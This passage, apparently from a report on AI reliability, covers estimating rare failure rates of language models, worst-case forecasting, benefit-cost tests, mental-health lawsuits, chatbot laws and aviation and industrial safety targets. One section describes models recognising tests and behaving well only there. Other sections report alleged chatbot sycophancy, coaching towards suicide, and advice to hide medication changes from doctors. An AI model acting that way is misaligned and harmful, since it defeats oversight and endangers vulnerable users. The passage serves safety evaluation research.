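Importance sampling has to produce examples of the failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether researchers could estimate a failure's probability without finding an example. They used very small models, with one, two or four layers, and defined a "failure" as the model predicting a particular token after random input, such as a string of Python code fragments. The failure rates, which they measured with about 4.3 billion samples, ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

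Two methods searched for inputs that triggered the token and used importance sampling to correct for the search. Another, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, worked without any triggering inputs. It recorded the model's internal activity on 65,536 ordinary inputs, split each record into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. It then counted how many of the roughly 4.3 billion combinations would produce the token. The count is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

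All the methods did better than plain sampling, and the search methods gave the best estimates. But Wu and Hilton describe a case where search would fail. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a seemingly random string of digits. It is practically impossible to find an input that produces one particular string, but it is easy to estimate that string's probability if the output behaves like a random draw. A model might similarly fail only on inputs that nobody can find in advance.

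Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that in this comparison Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true failure rates, which a developer would not have. Without that adjustment, search methods often found no trigger for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero.

Parulekar and Liu propose a different method, which estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. A probability of one in a billion, for instance, is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten, and a modest number of samples is enough to estimate each one. The method starts with a set of simulated internal states, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats.

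Which method did best depended on how much each kind of error counted. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method was more accurate than Quadratic Logit Decomposition on two of the three models and nearly tied with it on the third. When underestimates counted much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous system may therefore prefer the older method, but one who must investigate every warning may not.

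This research is still far from practical use on chatbots. It covers single tokens from tiny models, and a developer could easily block a worrying token. An agent's harmful behaviour may instead unfold over hundreds of steps.

### When forecasts come out too low

A forecast that is too high may delay a safe release, and one that is too low may lead to the release of a dangerous model. Schwarzer and Niekum identify three sources of error that explain why the method of Jones and colleagues can err in either direction.

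Chance variation in the highest test scores makes the forecast too high on average under the usual fitting procedure. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* gives the same analysis and calls this the safety-favourable direction. The forecast can also be wrong because it fits a straight line to a curved relationship. It is too low if scores rise faster than the line as queries become rarer, and too high if they rise more slowly.

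The most serious underestimates occur when the test set lacks a whole type of dangerous input. Suppose one prompt in 100 million leads a chatbot to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of these, while ten billion prompts from users would contain about 100. If the model's scores on ordinary prompts carry little information about these rare ones, no method of extrapolating from those scores can reliably estimate the failure rate.

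Underestimates were common on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took chatbot users' messages that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low even though the simulated deployment had only eight times as many prompts as the test.

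These results seem to conflict with those of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts tended to be slightly too high. But the two groups studied different behaviours and used different prompts, and Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the straight line may come more from the mix of prompts in a dataset than from the model. A developer therefore can't assume that a forecast will overestimate the risk just because an earlier one did.

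Schwarzer and Niekum train the model to make its failures easier to predict. During training, they repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the deployment's failures from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and about 0.3% of the prompts were especially effective attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold.

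A model can also become more predictable by becoming more likely to fail. When the researchers trained without a safeguard against this, the forecast improved but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore blocks changes that would improve the forecast by raising a risk score.

The improvement was smaller on the real toxic prompts. The first attempts ruined the models' ordinary replies. A gentler version left those replies normal, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 groups of prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its answer. When they checked longer answers, the trained model never revealed the password. Nobody has yet tried this training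 on a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

### Tests that resemble real use

Like the HC-RLHF test, these methods all assume, as does the rule of three, that the test inputs resemble those the model will receive in use. Jones and colleagues changed only the number of queries between their tests and their simulated deployments, and acknowledge that real attackers adapt to a model and that people use new models for new purposes. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even a tiny difference between test and deployment inputs can cause an arbitrarily large error if the deployment is big enough. The two sets can be similar on almost every input but differ on the few that cause the worst failures.

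A model can also behave differently because it recognises a test, as AISI suspected in its simulation with GPT-6 Astra. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental OpenAI training run. Researchers often detect it from a model's written reasoning, so they may miss cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't write that down.

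A model's ability to recognise tests distorts the results most when it recognises the tests for serious misconduct. If a model recognised a random fifth of its tests and behaved perfectly in them, the other four-fifths would still be a fair sample, and the upper bound on its failure rate after n clean trials would rise only from 3/n to 3.75/n. But tests for serious misconduct often put the model in an unusual situation with an obvious temptation, which may make them the easiest to recognise. The model could then pass every such test, however many were run, and still misbehave in a similar situation in real use.

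Wu and Hilton suggest one way to look for a model that behaves well only when it believes it is in training. A researcher would define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some probability, however small, to any input the model might receive after release, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic action over that distribution. The researcher would not have to guess which clue the model responds to. But this would require accurate estimates of extremely low probabilities for complex behaviour, which current methods can't provide.

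OpenAI has taken a more direct approach and built tests from real traffic. A developer can take past conversations, remove identifying details and have a new model write the next reply. The prompts come from real users, so the model has fewer clues that it is in a test. The sample also reflects how often different requests occur, unlike a collection of invented dangerous situations.

Tests that replay real conversations have limits. The earlier part of each conversation contains an older model's replies, and users may ask a more capable model for things they never asked its predecessor. An agent can't repeat an old purchase or delete the same files again, so the developer has to simulate its tools, and flaws in the simulation may show the model that it is being tested. The rule of three still applies, so a million conversations without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of two in a million.

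The strongest check on a forecast is to record it before release and compare it with the failure rate in use. The forecasting studies by Jones, Angell, Schwarzer and their colleagues instead used held-out prompts to stand in for deployment. Jones and colleagues propose continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, so that a developer can update the forecast as real queries arrive and see whether the model is getting closer to a failure. This could catch a gradual rise in risk, but not a failure caused by the first query of a new kind.

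## When is good average behaviour enough?

Good average behaviour is enough when a developer can notice and correct mistakes before they do much damage. The developer then doesn't need to forecast every rare failure. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, has described when this is true and how much total harm the mistakes could do.

### Low-stakes decisions

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. One example is a chatbot that writes captions for holiday photographs. If users begin to upload a kind of photograph missing from its training data, its captions may be poor for a while, but each poor caption does almost no harm and the developer can soon train the chatbot on the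 new photographs.

Retraining also has to keep working. An AI system that could quickly corrupt its own training data or seize resources could do lasting damage in a few decisions, so its setting would not be low-stakes even if its usual work were trivial.

Christiano's formal version uses three quantities:

- ρ is the most that one decision can cost, assuming the system decides well afterwards.
- k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up.
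- T is the total number of decisions.

The total loss is the gap between what the system achieves and what a model that always behaved as intended would achieve. In a low-stakes setting, the goal is to keep this loss within the order of

ρ × k × √T

Christiano splits the total loss into the losses from single decisions. He measures each loss as if all later decisions were good, so he can add the losses up. He then supposes that the system keeps training on the decisions it actually faces. For some learning problems, mathematicians have proved that the summed loss of such a system grows no faster than √T. The system learns from its early mistakes, so its average loss per decision shrinks. The factor k allows for delay, since the system can repeat a mistake until retraining corrects it.

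Suppose a system makes 100 million decisions worth $10 million in total, and retraining lags 1,000 decisions behind. Ignoring constant factors, the bound gives these results.

| Most that one decision can cost | Bound on total loss | Share of the $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $100,000 | 1% |
| $10,000 | $100 billion | 10,000 times the whole |

When the stakes of each decision are low, the developer can release the system and let it learn. The average loss is at most a tenth of a cent per decision, and that bound would fall to a hundredth of a cent over ten billion decisions. The bound is too large to be useful for high-stakes decisions, because a thousand of the worst mistakes before retraining catches up would wipe out the entire $10 million.

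The √T result requires the loss to be convex, which roughly means it is shaped like a single bowl, so every step downhill leads towards the lowest point. Neural network losses don't have this shape. For them, Christiano offers an informal argument that compares the system with the best model training could find. He considers the experiments he knows of broadly consistent with this argument, but they don't prove it.

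The argument also assumes that the developer can score each decision correctly. Christiano chose the low-stakes setting partly to isolate the problem of finding a good objective. If raters prefer flattery, the chatbot will learn to flatter them, and frequent retraining will only speed this up.

Low stakes in each decision don't guarantee a good overall outcome, either. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate in many tiny steps that people don't understand. Sycophancy might work like this, because one flattering answer does little harm and its recipient tends to rate it highly. Ratings would stay high even if millions of people were slowly becoming worse at settling arguments.

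### Comparing benefits with costs

A simpler test asks whether a use does more good than harm on average. Suppose that each use of a chatbot brings a benefit B, that a failure costs C, and that the chatbot fails with probability p. An average use is then worth B − pC, which is positive if

p < B / C

If a failed use brings no benefit, the exact limit is B / (B + C), which is almost the same as B / C when C is much larger than B. The two cases below use invented figures.

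| | Question about an airline's fares | Question about changing a medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of an answer | $5 | $5 |
| Average cost of a failure | $500 | $100,000 |
| Highest tolerable failure rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Trials without failure needed to show it | 300 | 60,000 |

The $500 covers a refund and the work of handling a complaint. The $100,000 figure is based on one wrong answer in 100 leading to a death, valued at $10 million. If every wrong answer were fatal, the tolerable error rate would be one in two million. A pharmacist who catches most mistakes would lower the average cost of a wrong answer and so raise the tolerable rate. The last row is calculated with the rule of three. By that estimate, a developer could check the airline chatbot in an afternoon, while the medical one would need a large and expensive test.

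The test adds up benefits and harms that may fall on different people. An airline might save $5 on a call while its customer loses $500. The test also compares using the chatbot with getting no answer, although the real alternative may be a person who makes mistakes too. Passing the test doesn't excuse a failure that the developer could easily have prevented.

### One failure per million users

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If one user in a million suffered a serious failure each week, that would be 1,200 people, or about 62,000 over a year. A single user's risk over that year would be only about one in 19,000.

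Scale doesn't change the ratio B/C, because benefits and costs both grow with the number of users. If ChatGPT were worth $1 a week to each user and caused one serious failure per million users a week, it would pass the test as long as a serious failure cost less than $1 million. But with more users, more harm occurs before a problem is corrected. OpenAI ended the GPT-4o sycophancy episode in about five days, which is fast for a product of that size. At the same failure rate, five days would still bring about 860 serious failures with today's number of users.

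Most uses of ChatGPT are more like the photograph captions than the medical question. A five-day correction would be quick enough if the worst outcome were a poor recipe or a clumsy email, but some users are in danger when they write.

### Conversations about mental health

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often people show signs of serious distress.

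| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. If the shares were unchanged in September 2026, about 840,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 1.8 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people belong to more than one group, so the numbers can't be added.

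These estimates are uncertain because such conversations are hard to detect. If 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will raise about 1,000 false alarms, more than the 700 real cases. OpenAI accepts some false alarms in order to miss fewer people, and it warns that its estimates may change substantially.

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. It tested the old and new versions of GPT-5 on different kinds of difficult conversations, with more than 1,000 of each kind, and used a language model to check whether the answers met its guidelines.

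| Test conversations | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Multiplying the remaining 8% in the first row by 840,000 users therefore wouldn't give the number of distressed users who get a bad answer. The choice of cases also made the August version look worse than it was in ordinary use, so the jump from 27% to 92% probably overstates the improvement.

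OpenAI's estimates from real traffic are more relevant. They show that answers that fell short of its guidelines dropped by 65% in difficult mental health conversations and in those about self-harm and suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. But a 65% reduction could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%. Without the starting rate, nobody outside the company can apply the B/C test.

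Experts also disagree about whether many borderline answers are bad. Clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 answers found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, but they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. A claim of one failure in a million would need a narrower definition of failure, such as giving instructions for self-harm.

After the update, the rate of invented answers on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions, rose from 49% to 52%. The increase is small, but it shows why a developer has to repeat its other tests after fixing one kind of failure.

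Later work addressed danger that becomes clear only over time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about worrying things a user said in earlier conversations. A separate model writes them, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In difficult tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within a single long conversation, the improvement was 50% for suicide and self-harm but only 16% for harm to others. Again, OpenAI reports the improvements but not the remaining failure rates.

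### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in spring 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and coached him towards suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls the suit the first of its kind against the company.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown significant risk factors for years before he used it. The company also argues that he misused the product. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the parents' complaint quoted parts of the chats that need more context.

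The 100 referrals are evidence that the chatbot behaved well many times. They don't rule out harmful answers at other times, so the referrals and the parents' central allegation could both be true. 100 good answers would easily outweigh a bad one in a conversation about a recipe, but with a suicidal teenager, one bad answer at the wrong moment might matter more than all the good ones.

The courts have yet to decide the case. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 such suits in February 2026. The court's order, *Order Re* (2026), lists the Raine case among them. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families, says in its *Case Update* that the suits all claim GPT-4o was a defective product. By August 2026 a judge had approved lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge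 approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

In a newer lawsuit, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the parents of Bowen Wan allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day schedule for stopping her epilepsy medicine and urged her to hide it from her doctors. She died in February 2026. The family's lawyers point out that OpenAI's Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models, lets users override its guidance on medical advice but not its ban on reproducing copyrighted text. They argue that medical advice should have had an equally firm limit. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model. No court has tested the allegations.

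A fixed rule would also make a chatbot less useful. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, and a chatbot that refused every question about medicines would withhold useful answers from many of them. A narrower rule against planning changes to a prescription would withhold far fewer.

### Liability for what a chatbot says

The law affects the B/C test because it can make the company that benefits from a chatbot pay for the chatbot's failures. A Canadian tribunal did this in 2024 in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot had told a customer that he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy required customers to apply before travelling, so the airline refused him the refund.

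Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said, and that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the company's website more than another. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, this was a small-claims decision that doesn't bind US courts. But the tribunal relied on ordinary principles such as reasonable care and reliance, and needed no special law for AI.

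Other ordinary legal theories may also apply, including deceptive business practices and apparent authority, where a customer reasonably believes that someone can speak for the company. A warning that answers may contain errors gives the company only some protection, and less if the chatbot works inside a customer's account, addresses the customer by name and states a specific payment deadline.

A chatbot can also fail without saying anything false. Under Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments, a bank must start a set procedure when a customer properly reports an error, even orally. A customer might tell the bank's chatbot "That transfer was not mine" and get a polite, accurate answer, but the report never reaches the fraud department. Whether the message qualifies as legal notice depends on the details, but a test that checks only for false statements would record a success either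 way.

A company can easily fix most mistakes about fares and refunds with money, so it can compare their cost with the savings. The law is less settled on claims over deaths. In an earlier suit against Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, the judge let most of a family's claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the chatbot's output.

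OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product. This matters because, in most US states, people injured by a defective product can win without proving that its maker was careless. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company made this argument in October 2026 against suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It also argued that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs amended their claims and that OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss those too.

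On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), they accuse it of misleading users about ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance, and they want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works. Florida had filed the first such suit in June. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI described its protections for young people and said that "no system can be perfect". That is true of every chatbot, but the claim about misleading users depends on whether OpenAI gave people an accurate idea of how often and how badly ChatGPT fails.

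### Companion-chatbot laws

Some US states now regulate companion chatbots, which maintain something like a personal relationship with the user. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws of 12 states as of September 2026. Those of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Five of the laws, including Colorado's, are broad enough to cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation. All but Hawaii's make exceptions for chatbots with business purposes or other narrow functions.

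All 12 laws require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and directing users to help. Oregon also requires companies to use clinical expertise in deciding what the chatbot does if a user still talks about suicide after being directed to help. Washington's law lets individuals sue over violations, according to Jones Walker's *Does Your Chatbot Have Trust Issues?* (2026).

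None of these duties sets a maximum failure rate. Most states require "reasonable measures" to protect minors, and a company could argue that it took them even if its chatbot occasionally failed. Connecticut is stricter and forbids a company to offer minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that it "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Taken literally, this is close to a worst-case standard, since a chatbot that has such an interaction once in a million conversations is still capable of it.

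New York signed a second law on 28 October 2026, which takes effect in January 2027. The Indian Express's *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* lists some of the 12 features it prohibits, including claims to be human, encouragement of self-harm and "flattery or sycophancy". The ban covers outputs "at any point during" an interaction with a minor, so good behaviour in the rest of the conversation may not excuse a violation. But the law doesn't define flattery, and a company can't measure how often its chatbot breaks the rule until it knows what counts as flattery. In Boston 25 News's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, asks where the line is between ordinary responsiveness and prohibited behaviour.

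California took a different approach in September 2026 with a law that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and undergo an independent audit. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the state's new rules also limit chatbot sessions. Limits on length could reduce failures that appear only in long conversations.

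### Stakes within a single product

ChatGPT as a whole can't be classed as low-stakes or high-stakes, because the stakes vary from one conversation to the next. Suppose a chatbot conversation is worth $1 on average and one in 1,000 is dangerous.

| | Ordinary conversations | Dangerous conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all conversations | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Cost of a failure | $10 | $100,000 |
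| Highest tolerable failure rate | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |

Averaged over all conversations, a failure would cost about $110, so the B/C test for the whole product would allow a failure rate of about 0.9%. A chatbot that fails in 0.1% of conversations would pass this test, but its average loss depends on which conversations it fails in. The loss is 11 cents per conversation if the failures are spread evenly, but $100, a hundred times the benefit, if the same 0.1% is made up of every dangerous conversation and no others. A developer therefore needs a separate failure rate for each kind of conversation.

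The product still affects how often dangerous conversations occur. Jones Walker advises companies to match their safeguards to the foreseeable risk, and contrasts a shopping assistant with an AI therapist. Software engineer Justin Angel, interviewed in *How Can Chatbots Be Made Safe for Psychiatric Patients* (Frances, 2025), says that inconsistent answers can be charming in a poem about daisies but dangerous in a psychiatric diagnosis. ChatGPT receives both kinds of request, sometimes from the same person.

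In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI was testing a system that switches to a more careful model when a conversation becomes sensitive (quoted in Willison, 2025). The system chooses a model for each message, so OpenAI can apply a stricter standard to sensitive messages without making every answer slower or more cautious.

Danger can also develop over months. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes a boy who had used ChatGPT for nearly three years for homework and hobbies. His family says he began asking about Stoic philosophy in January 2026, asked directly about ending his life in March and died in April, six months after OpenAI's update for such conversations. No court has yet examined these allegations. If they are accurate, his first questions would not have shown that the conversations were dangerous.

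Safety summaries are meant for cases where the warning signs appeared in earlier conversations. They may conflict with New York's new law, which The Indian Express says bars chatbots from using information about a minor's mental health from a previous session. The rule protects children's privacy, but without an exception for emergencies it could also prevent the chatbot from using a warning sign.

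A router protects only the users it identifies as in danger. Suppose that the careful model fails in one dangerous conversation in 100,000, the ordinary model fails in one in 1,000, and the router misses a tenth of dangerous conversations. The combined failure rate is then about one in 9,200. More than nine-tenths of the failures come from conversations that the router missed, so the ordinary model still has to respond well to a suicidal user.

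## How reliable must a model be where one failure can do serious harm?

Retraining a model can't undo a fatal dose or a chemical leak, so somebody has to decide in advance how rare such failures must be. Engineers in aviation and heavy industry set absolute targets. Developers of self-driving cars compare their systems with human drivers. In medicine and under the EU's AI Act, professionals, regulators and developers rely largely on their judgement.

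### One in a billion flight hours

The best-known absolute target for reliability comes from aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aeroplanes, ties how often a failure may occur to how severe it would be.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some physical discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
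| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | about 1 in a billion |

The limit in the last row applies to each failure condition, meaning each distinct way the aeroplane's systems can cause a catastrophe. An aeroplane has many of these, so its total risk can be higher than the limit. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on their agent study, leaves out this distinction when it summarises the row as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

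Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit comes from a rough calculation that British regulators made for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a limit of one in ten million for all such causes together. Checking the total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aeroplane had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values because aeroplanes designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

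The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable it is. Manufacturers therefore usually reach one in a billion by designing systems so that a catastrophe requires more than one failure. Suppose the main system fails once in a million hours, and its backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being broken without anyone knowing. If the two failures are independent, they coincide about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, engineers could support the main system's figure with about 3 million hours of failure-free testing, but they would need about 3 billion hours to test the combination directly.

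### The integrity levels of IEC 61508

Factories, refineries and power plants use IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems. IEC (1997), a draft of the first edition, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with separate targets for systems that act only occasionally and systems that act often or all the time.

| Level | Occasional use: chance of failure per demand | Frequent or continuous use: chance of dangerous failure per hour |
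|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

The certification company Intertek (2026) gives the same bands for the 2010 edition. Another revision is under way. CENELEC's *prEN IEC 61508-5:2025* (2025), a draft of the part on choosing a level, went out for a vote in May 2025.

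A system that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high belongs in the middle column. The equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs puts the boundary between the two columns at one demand per year. At that rate, the columns describe nearly the same risk. A shutdown system that faces one demand a year and fails on one demand in 10,000 leaves the plant unprotected about once in 10,000 years, or 88 million hours. That is close to the SIL 4 limit for continuous use, which is one failure in 100 million hours.

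The columns for occasional and continuous use are easy to confuse. Rabanser and colleagues describe SIL 4 as a dangerous failure probability below one in 100,000. For occasional use, that figure is the strictest end of the SIL 4 band, and a system can qualify while failing nearly ten times as often. For continuous use, one failure in 100,000 hours would not meet even SIL 1, the lowest level.

The IEC draft also bars manufacturers from claiming a target below one failure in 100,000 demands or one in a billion hours for a single system, because the drafters considered this the best that relatively complex systems could achieve. Manufacturers may claim a lower target for two sufficiently independent systems used together.

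### Why these targets suit components better than language models

A valve or a relay can fail in few ways. Engineers can test thousands of identical copies, measure how quickly they wear out, and calculate what happens when several fail together. The FAA applies its probability figures only to hazards that can be controlled statistically in this way.

Software fails because of design mistakes, which affect every copy, rather than wear. The IEC accepted that engineers could use reliability predictions to check the targets only for hardware. For design faults, engineers have to rely on qualitative methods and judgement. Putting a language model into a SIL 4 system therefore wouldn't give anyone a way to measure whether the model fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

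The FAA also acknowledges that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible. It accepts development assurance instead, in which the manufacturer defines the requirements, checks that none is missing, and verifies that the design meets them. This is hard to do for a chatbot because its developer can write down how it should behave but can't trace each rule to a particular part of the network, as a programmer can with ordinary code.

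A developer can set limits on how often even a complicated system fails, provided the kinds of failure can be listed. The FAA gives the example of a system that warns pilots of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be complicated, but it has only three kinds of failure: false alerts, misleading information and missing warnings. A language model that can only choose between "call an ambulance", "see a doctor" and "stay at home" also has few kinds of failure, and its developer could set a separate limit for each. Nobody can write such a list for an agent that can run any command on a hospital's computers.

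The FAA exempts evacuation equipment from its probability rules because emergencies vary too much for anyone to calculate a meaningful probability. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. The FAA also considers it infeasible to estimate the probability of pilots' mistakes. A manufacturer may rely on the crew to deal with a failure if the warning is clear, the workload is manageable and the task needs no exceptional skill. A language model is more like the crew than like a relay, because its behaviour depends on how it interprets a situation.

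Frequent updates add to the difficulty. An aircraft manufacturer that changes a certified design must at least assess how the change affects the existing safety analysis. Under IEC 61508, a developer must return to an earlier stage of the process after any modification that affects safety. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and nobody could have predicted from a list of those changes which behaviours they would affect.

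An absolute target can still be useful. A company can decide that a fatal error must be rarer than one in a million and refuse to deploy a system until it has convincing evidence that the system meets that target. The target then determines how much evidence the company needs, though it may not yet be possible to gather that much for a language model.

### Human drivers as a standard

A developer who can't meet an absolute target may still be able to show that a model does better than people. Alyssa Vance made the case for taking this comparison seriously in *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022). She argued that self-driving cars had progressed much more slowly than image and text models because driving requires the very low rate of disasters that people achieve, while machine-learning benchmarks measure average performance.

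US drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, one decision in ten billion is fatal, which is ten nines of reliability. Vance cited a reliability of about 99.997% for Redwood Research's injury filter, which is a failure rate five orders of magnitude higher. A standard benchmark can't detect such differences. The test set for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has only 10,000 images, and a few are ambiguous even to people.

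She made similar estimates for other work. Cosmetic surgery kills about one healthy patient in 300,000. If an operation includes 200 chances to make a fatal mistake, surgeons get each one right 99.999998% of the time. McDonald's serves 70 million people a day. She assumed that about ten employees a year yell racial slurs at a customer and that news outlets report one of them, which gives one incident per 2.5 billion customers. When Vance worked on an automated drive-through for McDonald's, its language model wasn't allowed to write any text, and people approved every line in advance.

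Vance called these estimates rough, and some depend heavily on a guess. If news outlets report only one slur in 1,000, the rate is one in 25 million customers. The estimate for drivers depends just as much on the assumed number of decisions per mile. One decision per mile would give drivers eight nines of reliability, and 10,000 would give them twelve, with the same number of deaths. Comparing rates per mile or per operation avoids this problem.

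Her term "worst-case performance" also needs care, because deaths per mile is an average over all the miles people drive, including easy ones. It measures how often the worst outcome occurs, not how a driver would behave in the most difficult situation possible.

In the comments on Vance's essay, one reader also objected that drivers don't make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, because they can correct most mistakes with the next decision, for instance by steering back into the lane. Others gave engineers part of the credit for safe driving, since they have spent a century designing roads and cars so that ordinary mistakes rarely kill. Surgery was also once far deadlier, and became safer through better tools, procedures and training. People's low failure rate therefore depends partly on the systems around them, which may protect less well against a machine's mistakes.

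The commenters also disagreed about which drivers to compare with. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, and one commenter wanted a self-driving car to match a rested, attentive person instead. Another replied that the car should be compared with the drivers it actually replaces. Suppose that impaired drivers cover a tenth of all miles and cause 6 deaths per 100 million miles, while everyone else causes 0.6. The average is then 1.14. A self-driving car that causes 0.9 would save lives if it replaced all drivers. If it replaced only sober taxi drivers, it would increase deaths, and if it mainly took drunk people home from bars, it would save far more lives per mile than if it replaced all drivers.

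Researchers at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, examined 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel up to January 2025. They reported 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. This is strong evidence about serious injuries, although the company produced it. It is much weaker evidence about deaths, because 56.7 million miles is only about a fifth of the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated a developer would need to drive without a fatal accident.

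### When replacing a person is worthwhile

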